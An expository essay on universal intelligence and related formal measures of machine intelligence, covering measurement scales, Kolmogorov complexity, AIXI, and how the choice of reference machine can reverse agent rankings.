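# Universal intelligence and optimization power as absolute measures of intelligence

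## What must a measure supply before "intelligence is accelerating" can be true or false?

Universal intelligence and optimization power are two formal measures of intelligence that do not use human test scores. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed universal intelligence, which scores an agent on its success across a very wide range of tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed optimization power, which scores an achievement by how improbable it was. Both bear on an old prediction that machine intelligence will one day grow faster and faster. That prediction requires a quantity that can grow, and the familiar candidate, the IQ score, only compares people with other people.

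The prediction goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This argument needs very little measurement, because "better" is only a comparison. But a series of machines that each improve on the last might still level off if the improvements keep shrinking, and "explosion" implies something about the size of the improvements. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which one estimate had set at 100,000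 million pounds or more. This is a monetary value, and he gave no unit for intelligence itself.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad identifies three components of what he calls a singularity hypothesis: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. He disputes the claim about growth but grants the quantity for the sake of argument, though he asks what notion of intelligence could make some of the largest growth figures true.

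The third component already depends heavily on the first. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a machine two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent. He also quotes David Chalmers, who discusses a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Loosemore and Goertzel state a ratio and Chalmers compares the sizes of two gaps, so neither claim can be true or false without a scale on which ratios or gaps are meaningful.

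### Two senses of growth, three kinds of scale

"Growth rate" can mean relative or absolute growth. Relative growth is the percentage change in a quantity over time, so in Thorstad's example a move from 1 to 2 units of intelligence counts as the same growth as a move from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is the change in units, so a move from 1 to 2 counts the same as a move from 2 to 3. A quantity that runs 1, 2, 4, 8 is accelerating in the absolute sense, because its increments keep getting larger, but its relative growth is a steady 100 percent per step. Constant relative growth is exponential, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with twenty years if it doubled every two. Many models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which accelerates in both senses. If the level at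 time *t* is *C*/(*T* − *t*), with *C* and *T* fixed, the relative growth rate is 1/(*T* − *t*), which increases without limit as *t* approaches *T*.

All these statements are about numbers, and numbers can have properties that the things they stand for lack. Measurement theory, the study of when numerical relations correspond to real ones, has a test for this. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible rescaling. An admissible rescaling changes the numbers but keeps all the information the measurement provided. Which rescalings are admissible depends on the type of scale. Three types from the commonly used classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens matter for growth.

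An ordinal scale records only order. Someone who can only compare two rods side by side can still number a pile of rods from shortest to longest, but any other increasing series of numbers would serve equally well. If three successive machines score 1, 2 and 4 on an ordinal scale of intelligence, scores of 1, 2 and 2.5 would carry exactly the same information. Yet progress speeds up on the first set of scores and slows down on the second. Replacing every positive score *x* with *x*/(1 + *x*) preserves every ranking but keeps all scores below 1, even if the original scores rise to infinity. An ordinal scale can therefore show that each machine beats the one before it, but nothing more about growth. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classes scales of intelligence as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals, but notes that such scales are attempts to approximate something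 stronger.

On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero point is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard examples, since converting one into the other means multiplying by a constant and adding another. Suppes and Zinnes take three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit. The first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, so the warming sped up on either scale. Ratios of the temperatures themselves depend on the scale. A day at 110 degrees Fahrenheit is 1.10 times a day at 100, but in Celsius the same two days are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. An interval scale of intelligence would therefore be enough to measure absolute growth and its acceleration, but not percentage growth. It could show that gains were doubling, but not that intelligence was doubling. Adding 10 to every score, which an interval scale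 allows, turns scores of 1, 2 and 4 into 11, 12 and 14. The second increase is still double the first, but a steady growth rate of 100 percent becomes 9 percent and then 17 percent.

A ratio scale has a zero that nobody chose, so only its unit is open to choice. Length is measured on such a scale, and a rod twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Temperature is on a ratio scale in kelvin but not in Celsius, whose zero was chosen by convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30. Relative growth, doubling times and orders of magnitude all need a ratio scale. For length, the justification is physical, since laying two equal rods end to end produces double the length. There is no comparably obvious way to produce an agent of double the intelligence.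 Stevens denied that physical addition is the only route to a ratio scale, but he did require some operation for establishing that two ratios are equal. He also thought that psychologists could do without a definition of zero intelligence, because human attributes usually vary over a range that is small compared with their overall level. That is reasonable for people, but it does not support a claim that machines will pass through several orders of magnitude of intelligence.

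A statement can easily get around the meaningfulness test by naming its scale. "The Fahrenheit reading rose by 10 percent" is either true or false. Suppes and Zinnes accept this, but answer that such a statement describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of scale, because no meteorological experiment could single out Fahrenheit as the right one. Likewise, anyone with a formula for intelligence can correctly say that the score doubled, even when an equally good version of the formula would have shown it rising by a tenth.

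A measure of intelligence can depend partly on convention, as temperature measurement does, but reasonable alternatives to its conventions should give the same answer about whether intelligence is accelerating. The physicist Ernst Mach observed that thermometric fluids expand at different rates, and that those rates are not linearly related, so thermometers filled with different fluids can give different answers about whether two rises in temperature were equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mach thought there was no fact about whether the rises were equal until people chose a standard fluid. Realists about measurement reply that different procedures often give similar results, and that the best explanation is that they all measure a real property. We don't have to settle that dispute to require that a measure of intelligence give the same answer under reasonable alternative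 conventions.

### What the two proposals have to deliver

IQ fails as a measure of machine growth, even if the tests are good, because a score places an individual relative to a group, as Legg and Hutter (2007) stress in *Universal Intelligence*. The original quotient divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests instead fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. If everybody improved and the testers then recalibrated, the average would still be 100. Legg and Hutter add that some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that new technology would keep shifting the distribution. They conclude that machines call for "an absolute measure".

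"Absolute" in that phrase means that the scale does not rest on a comparison with humans. Measurement theorists use the term "absolute scale" for something else, a scale that allows no rescaling whatever, such as a count of the people in a room, where the answer is 7 and there is no unit to change. A measure can be absolute in Legg and Hutter's sense and still be merely ordinal. Freedom from the human yardstick is thus one requirement among several, and a proposal that is to make growth claims true or false has to meet five:

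1. It assigns one number to any agent at all. Legg and Hutter want a definition that covers humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, without restriction to particular senses, environments, goals or hardware.
2. It uses no human yardstick, neither a reference population nor a set of tasks that matter only because people find them hard. Legg and Hutter give mental arithmetic as a warning: it once seemed a hallmark of intelligence and is trivial for a machine.
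3. Its differences are meaningful, for claims about absolute growth, and its ratios too, for claims about relative growth.
4. It involves no arbitrary choice that changes the verdict. Switching from inches to centimetres is harmless, whereas a choice that turns acceleration into deceleration is not.
5. It comes with some way to estimate the number. A quantity that nobody can estimate may well be growing exponentially, but no one could ever find out.

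These requirements are hard to satisfy together. The surest way to satisfy the fifth is to pick a few hundred tasks and count successes, which gives a number anyone can compute. But the choice of tasks then violates the fourth and very likely the second. Legg and Hutter instead include every computable task, which makes the fifth hard to satisfy.

### Agents, programs and bits

Both proposals draw on a small stock of ideas from computer science and information theory.

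An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number that measures how well the agent is doing), and the agent acts again. For a rat in a maze, the actions are turns, the observations are what it sees and smells, and the reward is food. Formally, the agent is only a rule, called a *policy*, that picks an action after every possible history of observations and rewards. Like animal psychologists, Legg and Hutter chose rewards because they cannot explain the task to the subject. They concede that a low score may mean the subject could not solve the task or only that it never worked out what the task was.

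A *program* is a finite list of instructions that can always be written as a string of zeros and ones. Defining precisely what a program can do requires a machine to run it on, and theorists use the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are *universal*, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a suitable description of it. An everyday computer with unlimited memory would be universal, and so is practically every programming language. There are infinitely many universal machines. They can all carry out the same computations, but the program for a given job may be short on one and long on another. The universal machine a theorist chooses is called the *reference machine*, and choosing it is in effect choosing a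 programming language. An environment is *computable* if some program can calculate its responses or, where chance is involved, their probabilities.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program must contain nearly the whole record. Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity as a number, and simplicity already plays a part in ordinary intelligence tests. In Raven's progressive matrices, the subject picks the shape that best continues a sequence. Legg and Hutter observe that the right answer is the one predicted by the simplest explanation of the sequence.

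Program length is measured in *bits*, one for each zero or one. Improbability is also measured in bits, and an event with probability *p* has −log₂ *p* of them. A fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of improbability, three heads in a row (probability 1/8) have 3, and ten heads in a row (1/1,024) have 10. Halving the probability adds one bit, and an event that is certain has none. The two measures are related because someone who typed zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin would produce a particular *n*-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is an improbability of *n* bits.

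Good used the same formula for another purpose in the chapter that introduced the intelligence explosion. He measured the information in a proposition as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a person initially gives to its being true. He called this subjective information, and thought the existence of an objective counterpart slightly more controversial. A measurement in bits is only as objective as the probability used to calculate it. Going from 10 bits to 20 also doubles the number of bits while making the event about a thousand times less likely, so a series of feats, each a thousand times less probable than the one before, adds about 10 bits each time.

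## How does universal intelligence give an agent a score?

Legg and Hutter started by comparing ten definitions of human intelligence from psychology, including those of Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, and the American Psychological Association. All ten describe an individual who deals with an environment and does well or badly in it. Most also stress learning, which implies that the individual does not know the environment fully in advance. From this comparison, Legg and Hutter drew the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Universal intelligence, written Υ (a capital upsilon), is a mathematical version of that definition.

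### From the definition to the formula

An environment here is a complete test that includes the goal, because its rewards define what counts as success. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receives a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

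Legg and Hutter measure the success of agent π in environment μ by its expected total reward, V(π, μ). They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V(π, μ) always lies between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the total could be infinite over an unlimited run, and one environment with enormous rewards could outweigh all the others. Agents can also earn their rewards at different times, so their ranking can depend on how long the test runs. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer takes the lead after 640 cycles and keeps it. The usual way to handle infinite totals and differences in timing is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent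 looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks need a longer view whatever factor the tester picks. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition, and a free discount factor would have produced a different definition for each value. Limiting the total reward instead makes the timing of rewards part of the environment.

The limit suits a game better than the real world, which does not provide rewards, as Legg and Hutter concede. In people the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, and a more accurate model would have a separate system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, Legg and Hutter treat this system as part of the environment. If the agent controlled it, the framework would be meaningless, because a perfect agent could always give itself the maximum reward.

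The "wide range" consists of every computable environment that respects the limit on rewards. A larger class would include environments with no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests. Computability is a mild restriction. Games of chance qualify because only their probabilities have to be computable. Legg and Hutter point out that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law that is uncomputable in this sense.

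The environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Number series and Raven's matrices in intelligence tests both rely on this principle. A person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. Similarly, when an agent has seen only part of its environment, many hypotheses fit what it has seen. If simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple hypotheses will do better on average.

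An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty, because the agent's hypotheses are about the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward. For example, an environment that has an intricate structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex, even though any agent will succeed in it.

The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of −K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. To get an agent's universal intelligence, one multiplies its expected reward in each environment by the weight of that environment and adds up the results:

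Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all environments μ in the class.

Legg and Hutter use a type of reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. This guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose, unrealistically, that there are only three environments: a guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits, a maze with 3 bits and a board game with 5 bits. A specialist plays the board game perfectly but does poorly in the other two. A generalist does fairly well in the guessing game, less well in the maze and worst in the board game.

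| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Board game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The specialist's score is 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32, or about 0.106. The generalist's is 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.206.

The generalist scores almost twice as high as the specialist, despite a lower plain average (0.40 against 0.47), because the weights favor the environments where the generalist does better. Raising the specialist's reward in the guessing game by 0.125 would add as much to its score as its complete mastery of the board game does.

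The full sum also depends mostly on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a paper on other ways of comparing agents, lists this as a defect: almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance in the remaining few almost completely determines the score. Some such threshold must exist because the weights have a finite total, so all the environments beyond a certain complexity together count for almost nothing. An agent that improved greatly only in those environments would barely raise its score. The figure of 100 is debatable, because complex environments are so numerous that their tiny weights add up.

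### AIXI and the ranking of agents

Legg and Hutter do not calculate any actual scores, but they argue informally for a ranking of simple agents. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom because it exploits no regularities, even simple ones. Only an agent trying to fail would do worse. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low because, like the specialist, it can do only one thing, and chess has a small weight. A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of its observations and actions, with statistics on the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest estimated reward in the next cycle, and otherwise it acts at random.

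A learner with a longer memory ranks higher still. One environment in the paper gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the agent only has to alternate between two actions. The basic learner cannot discover this because its table does not connect an action with the one before it, but a learner that keeps statistics on the last two cycles can. Planning brings a further improvement. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb up for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and receives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that maximises only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves, while one that maximises the sum of the next two rewards climbs.

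These arguments are plausible, but Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. They do not know where a human would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It uses the score's weights as its initial degrees of belief about which environment it is in. After each observation and reward, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that observation and reward in that environment, so any environment that the evidence rules out gets a weight of zero. AIXI then considers every possible course of future interaction and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward across the remaining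 environments. In the example with three environments, AIXI would at first weight the guessing game, the maze and the board game in the proportions 8 to 4 to 1. If it then observed something impossible in the guessing game and equally probable in the other two, it would be 80 percent confident that it was in the maze.

No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Even AIXI does not get every available reward. If going left on the first move earns everything in one environment and going right earns everything in another, no policy can succeed in both, because the agent has to move before it knows which environment it is in. Hutter also proved that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this, which is better evidence of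 its power than its top score. But AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it.

### Is the score free of a human standpoint?

Legg and Hutter say their definition is formal, covers any system that can exchange signals with an environment, depends on no subjective criteria, and is "in no way anthropocentric". Their main argument is that all proposed models of computation have turned out to be equally powerful, so computation appears to be a fundamental property rather than the product of a particular culture or species.

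Legg and Hutter concede that the weights depend on the reference machine, because program lengths do. Changing the machine alters each weight by at most a constant factor, but this can be enough to reverse the order of two agents. On a machine where the board game took 2 bits and the guessing game 5, the specialist in the table would score 0.281 and the generalist 0.119. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they suggest limiting the complexity of the machine itself. They admit that nobody has found an elegant solution, and later results have made the problem look worse.

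Fixing the choice of machine would still not explain why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcome the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They object that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They see simplicity and complexity side by side in nature, as when elementary particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies. Machine-learning theorists do have arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, but these concern how much computation is needed and how reliable predictions are, and do not assume that the truth is simple.

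The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is a precise measure of simplicity once you choose a reference machine. The complaint about likelihood is harder to answer. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so any weights with a finite total must give very little to sufficiently complex environments. But this does not settle how quickly the weights should fall, or which of the simpler environments should get the most. Weights that favoured one 40-bit environment over every 10-bit environment would be just as consistent.

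One could try to compare agents without weights. In the decision theory that Dominitz and Manski prefer, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. By that standard, neither the specialist nor the generalist in the table ranks as more intelligent, because each does better than the other in some environments. Dominance gives a partial ranking rather than a number, so it can't measure growth in intelligence. Only the weights combine performance in many environments into a single number, so their weak foundation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure growth.

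François Chollet makes a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that trying to escape the human standpoint is a mistake. He begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem is weighted equally. Legg and Hutter had replied to critics that the theorem does not apply to Υ, because its weights are unequal. Chollet concludes from the theorem that an algorithm has to suit its problems, and that this is true of human intelligence too.

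Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, so a varied set of tests would reveal a common factor of general fitness. Yet the fittest person alive could not function on the surface of Venus, or in most of the universe. Chollet argues that human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a plane, but they do much worse when they look for the longest one. They solve two-dimensional shape puzzles very well but effectively cannot solve four-dimensional ones.

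Chollet therefore thinks that any measure of intelligence needs a defined scope of tasks, and that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective. He thinks human-relevant tasks are the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess at present. "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary," he writes, and he names universal intelligence as a position he disagrees with. His own measure is of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes the skill the system reaches, multiplied by how far the task requires it to generalise, and divided by the prior knowledge and experience it needed. The tester also assigns each task a value. A system that started with all the answers would score poorly on this measure but could have a high Υ. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark in the same tradition, scores systems on the number of actions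 they need to solve an unfamiliar environment. A system beats the benchmark when it is at least as efficient as people.

Legg and Hutter could accept that people can only test human-relevant tasks, since this limits testing rather than what intelligence is. The point about value is more damaging, because universal intelligence also has a scope, and its weights amount to a judgement about which parts of that scope matter most. No human goals enter into this judgement, and for many environments there is another, only slightly longer to describe, that rewards the opposite behaviour. But a scale that is free of human goals may still not track what people mean by intelligence. If some machine-learning algorithms did score about as high as people, many would conclude that Υ measures something else.

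A defender of the formula can meet this worry by keeping the sum but narrowing the class of environments to tasks of human interest. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, goes further for practical reasons and uses a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a performance score between 0 and 1. This sum is far easier to calculate, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, and if they choose according to what matters to people, the measure again depends on a human standard. Some of the theory is also lost, because an agent that is optimal for the narrower class has no guarantee of doing well in environments outside it. Another option is to keep every environment and raise the weights of the tasks that matter to people, but somebody still has to decide which tasks those are. Legg and Hutter have themselves returned to human comparisons. *From AGI to ASI*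 (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

### Time and computation

The formula represents an agent only by its policy, and the environment waits as long as necessary for each action. If one machine answers in a millisecond and another takes a year to reach the same answer every time, they have the same policy and therefore the same Υ. Memory, energy and hardware don't affect the score either. The score does depend on how much data an agent needs, since an agent that learns from few observations has more time to collect rewards.

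Legg and Hutter deliberately leave limits on computing resources out of their definition. Other definitions include resources, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real machine is already subject to them, so the definition does not need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor would anyone call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table of precomputed answers would have a high Υ if it worked in enough environments.

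The rat example is a good argument about brain size but a weaker one about time. Legg and Hutter also remark that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually solve a problem without much intelligence. Trying them out in the environment usually lowers an agent's score, because the agent misses rewards in the meantime. But searching through them internally between two actions doesn't lower the score.

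Υ does not directly count computing speed, which matters because claims about growth in intelligence often rely on faster hardware. If engineers move a program to a computer that is a thousand times faster and it still chooses the same actions, its Υ stays the same. Speed can raise the score only if it changes the policy, for instance by letting a machine with one second per action find better actions in that second. A physical machine can therefore have many different scores depending on how long it has for each action, so anyone who reports its Υ has to state that time.

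A measure of intelligence can take resources into account. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk efficiency as things that could be added to his definition. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* scores an algorithm together with its hardware, so the same algorithm can score lower on a computer that completes fewer tasks. Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence out of each unit of computation a key goal of artificial intelligence, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence. By their definition, a machine does not become more intelligent if it does the same work with a thousandth of the computation.

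## How far does the score depend on the reference machine?

Changing the machine reversed the ranking of the specialist and the generalist. How much such reversals matter for the real formula depends on how much an environment's complexity can differ between two machines. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem, by which an object's Kolmogorov complexity differs between any two reference machines by at most c bits, where the constant c depends on the machines but not on the object.

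The proof works because universal machines can simulate each other. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with the programming languages LISP and Python. Suppose the shortest Python program that prints a certain text is 20,000 bits long, and a Python interpreter written in LISP takes 5,000 bits. The interpreter followed by the Python program is a LISP program that prints the text, so the shortest LISP program that does so is at most 25,000 bits long. A LISP interpreter written in Python limits the length of the shortest Python program in the same way, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

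The constant hardly matters for long objects. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). A few hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace*, his example.

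The constant is also tolerable in sequence prediction. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length, drops the programs that the data contradict, and predicts with the rest. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of mistakes this predictor makes on any computable sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the reference machine therefore adds only a constant to this limit, and on an endless sequence the predictor eventually stops making mistakes with either machine.

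The constant in the invariance theorem can be huge. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with an ordinary machine and the record of a million coin tosses. He defines a second machine that prints this record when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the second machine passes the rest to the ordinary machine, so it is still universal. The complexity of the record falls from about a million bits on the ordinary machine to one bit on the second. The theorem still holds for these two machines, but with a constant of about a million bits.

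### From a constant to a factor

In universal intelligence, each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a difference of c bits changes the weight by a factor of 2^c. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes how an additive constant likewise becomes a multiplicative one for the probabilities of strings. Since rewards are never negative, the theorem guarantees only that an agent's new score is between 1/2^c and 2^c times its old score.

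This guarantee barely constrains a score between 0 and 1. If an agent scores 0.3 and the constant is only 10 bits, a factor of 1,024, its score on another reference machine must lie between 0.0003 and 307. The upper limit rules out nothing, since no score can exceed 1. With a constant of 100 bits, the low end of what Kolmogorov thought reasonable, the factor is about 10^30. Even a constant of one bit could reverse the ranking of two agents, because one agent's score could double from 0.3 to 0.6 while the other's fell from 0.4 to 0.2.

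These are worst cases. If a new machine lengthened the program for every environment by exactly 10 bits, all scores would shrink by the same factor, leaving rankings and ratios unchanged. The ranking can change only if program lengths change by different amounts for different environments, and the theorem's only limit on those changes is the constant.

Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows how extreme this can be. For any chosen environment, it constructs a universal machine that gives that environment a weight of 1/2 and all the others together almost none. The one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, and every other program needs a long row of zeros in front of it. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together weigh at most 1/2,048. If the chosen environment is the board game, the specialist scores at least 0.5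 and the generalist barely more than 0.1. Hibbard also pointed out that the chosen environment could contain a table of AIXI's possible moves over the first n steps and give no reward for them. On a machine that favoured this environment, another agent could outscore AIXI.

### Heaven, hell and dogma

Seven years later, Jan Leike and Hutter proved more general results, which they call "entirely negative". Their version of the score explicitly discounts later rewards and covers a slightly larger class of environments. It also allows any universal prior, meaning any set of positive weights on all the environments that add up to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below.

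Their main tool is a simple lemma about mixing. If you shrink all the weights in a universal prior by the same factor and give some or all of the freed weight to any one environment, the result is still a universal prior, because every environment still has a positive weight. A universal prior can therefore put 99 percent of its weight on a single environment, as long as the remaining 1 percent covers all the others.

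Leike and Hutter use this lemma to make AIXI fail. Suppose that AIXI, built with an ordinary prior, always begins by going left. Now consider an environment in which going left on the first move leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first move leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. Put 0.99 of the weight on this environment and multiply the ordinary prior by 0.01. The new scores are:

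- AIXI: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × its old score, which is at most 0.01.
- An agent that always goes right: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × its old score, which is at least 0.99.

The same calculation works with any positive number in place of 0.01, so AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while an agent that ignores its observations scores almost 1. The original formula can't give a single environment a weight above 0.5, because the shortest usable program is one bit long. But Hibbard's machine would still give AIXI a score of almost 0 and the agent that goes right a score of at least 0.5.

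If a similar environment has 0.999 of the weight, every agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999 and every agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001. Only an agent that chooses its first move at random can score in between. Two agents that differ only in their first move can therefore score at opposite ends of the scale.

These examples keep the agent the same and change the measure, but one can also keep an ordinary measure and change the prior that AIXI is built with. Leike and Hutter do this with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, they define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary prior by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

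With ε = 0.01, the enforcing environment starts with 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so AIXI assigns 99 percent probability to disobedience leading to hell. While AIXI obeys, both alternatives assign the same probability to everything it observes, so its confidence never changes. Disobeying has an expected reward of at most 0.0099, because only the remaining 1 percent offers any reward. AIXI therefore obeys as long as the policy's expected reward stays above 0.01, and it never discovers that it could have disobeyed safely.

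The policy can be very bad. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic AIXI follows a policy that gets every third bit right, although guessing by coin toss would get half of them right on average. In another example, AIXI faces several slot machines and can get stuck on any one that pays something on average.

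An agent that tries to minimise its reward gets the lowest possible score on the ordinary measure, and some computable policies come very close to that score. AIXI also scores close to the minimum if it has a dogmatic prior that enforces such a policy, because it imitates the policy for so long that later rewards hardly count. If a dogmatic prior instead supplies the weights of the measure, the policy it enforces scores almost as high as any agent can. This holds for every computable policy, including one that does nothing, though the highest possible score need not be near 1.

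AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but it can score near the bottom if the priors differ. The latest literature still presents it as the top of the scale, and Genewein and colleagues describe it as the upper bound of the measure "by definition". Hutter's proof that AIXI converges to the optimum does not rule out a low score, because it applies only to classes of environments in which a single agent can converge everywhere, and the class of all computable environments is not one of them. The problem is exploration, since a predictor sees the next bit of the sequence whatever it guessed, but an agent does not see what would have happened if it had acted differently. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but its initial biases about other actions can last forever.

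Leike and Hutter mention an exception. An agent like AIXI approaches the optimum whatever its prior if it can always get back to any situation it has left and looks further and further ahead as time passes. Restricting the measure to environments that allow such recovery would remove the threat of hell, but it would also exclude every task in which a mistake can be permanent.

Dominance also can't rank agents without the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other in the class of all computable environments. Whenever two agents choose different actions, some environment rewards the first forever for its choice and punishes the second. Even an agent that seems hopeless therefore does better than AIXI in some environment. Every comparison between agents in this class depends on the weights, which the reference machine determines.

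### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, and nobody who set out to measure intelligence would choose one by accident. But excluding such machines requires a criterion, and the usual technical definitions don't provide one. Some textbooks require only that a machine's complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Others also require that it can imitate any other machine after reading a fixed string. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every machine that meets the first definition, there is one that meets the stricter definition and assigns exactly the same complexities, so adopting the stricter definition doesn't rule out any biases. On some universal machines, every complexity is an even number.

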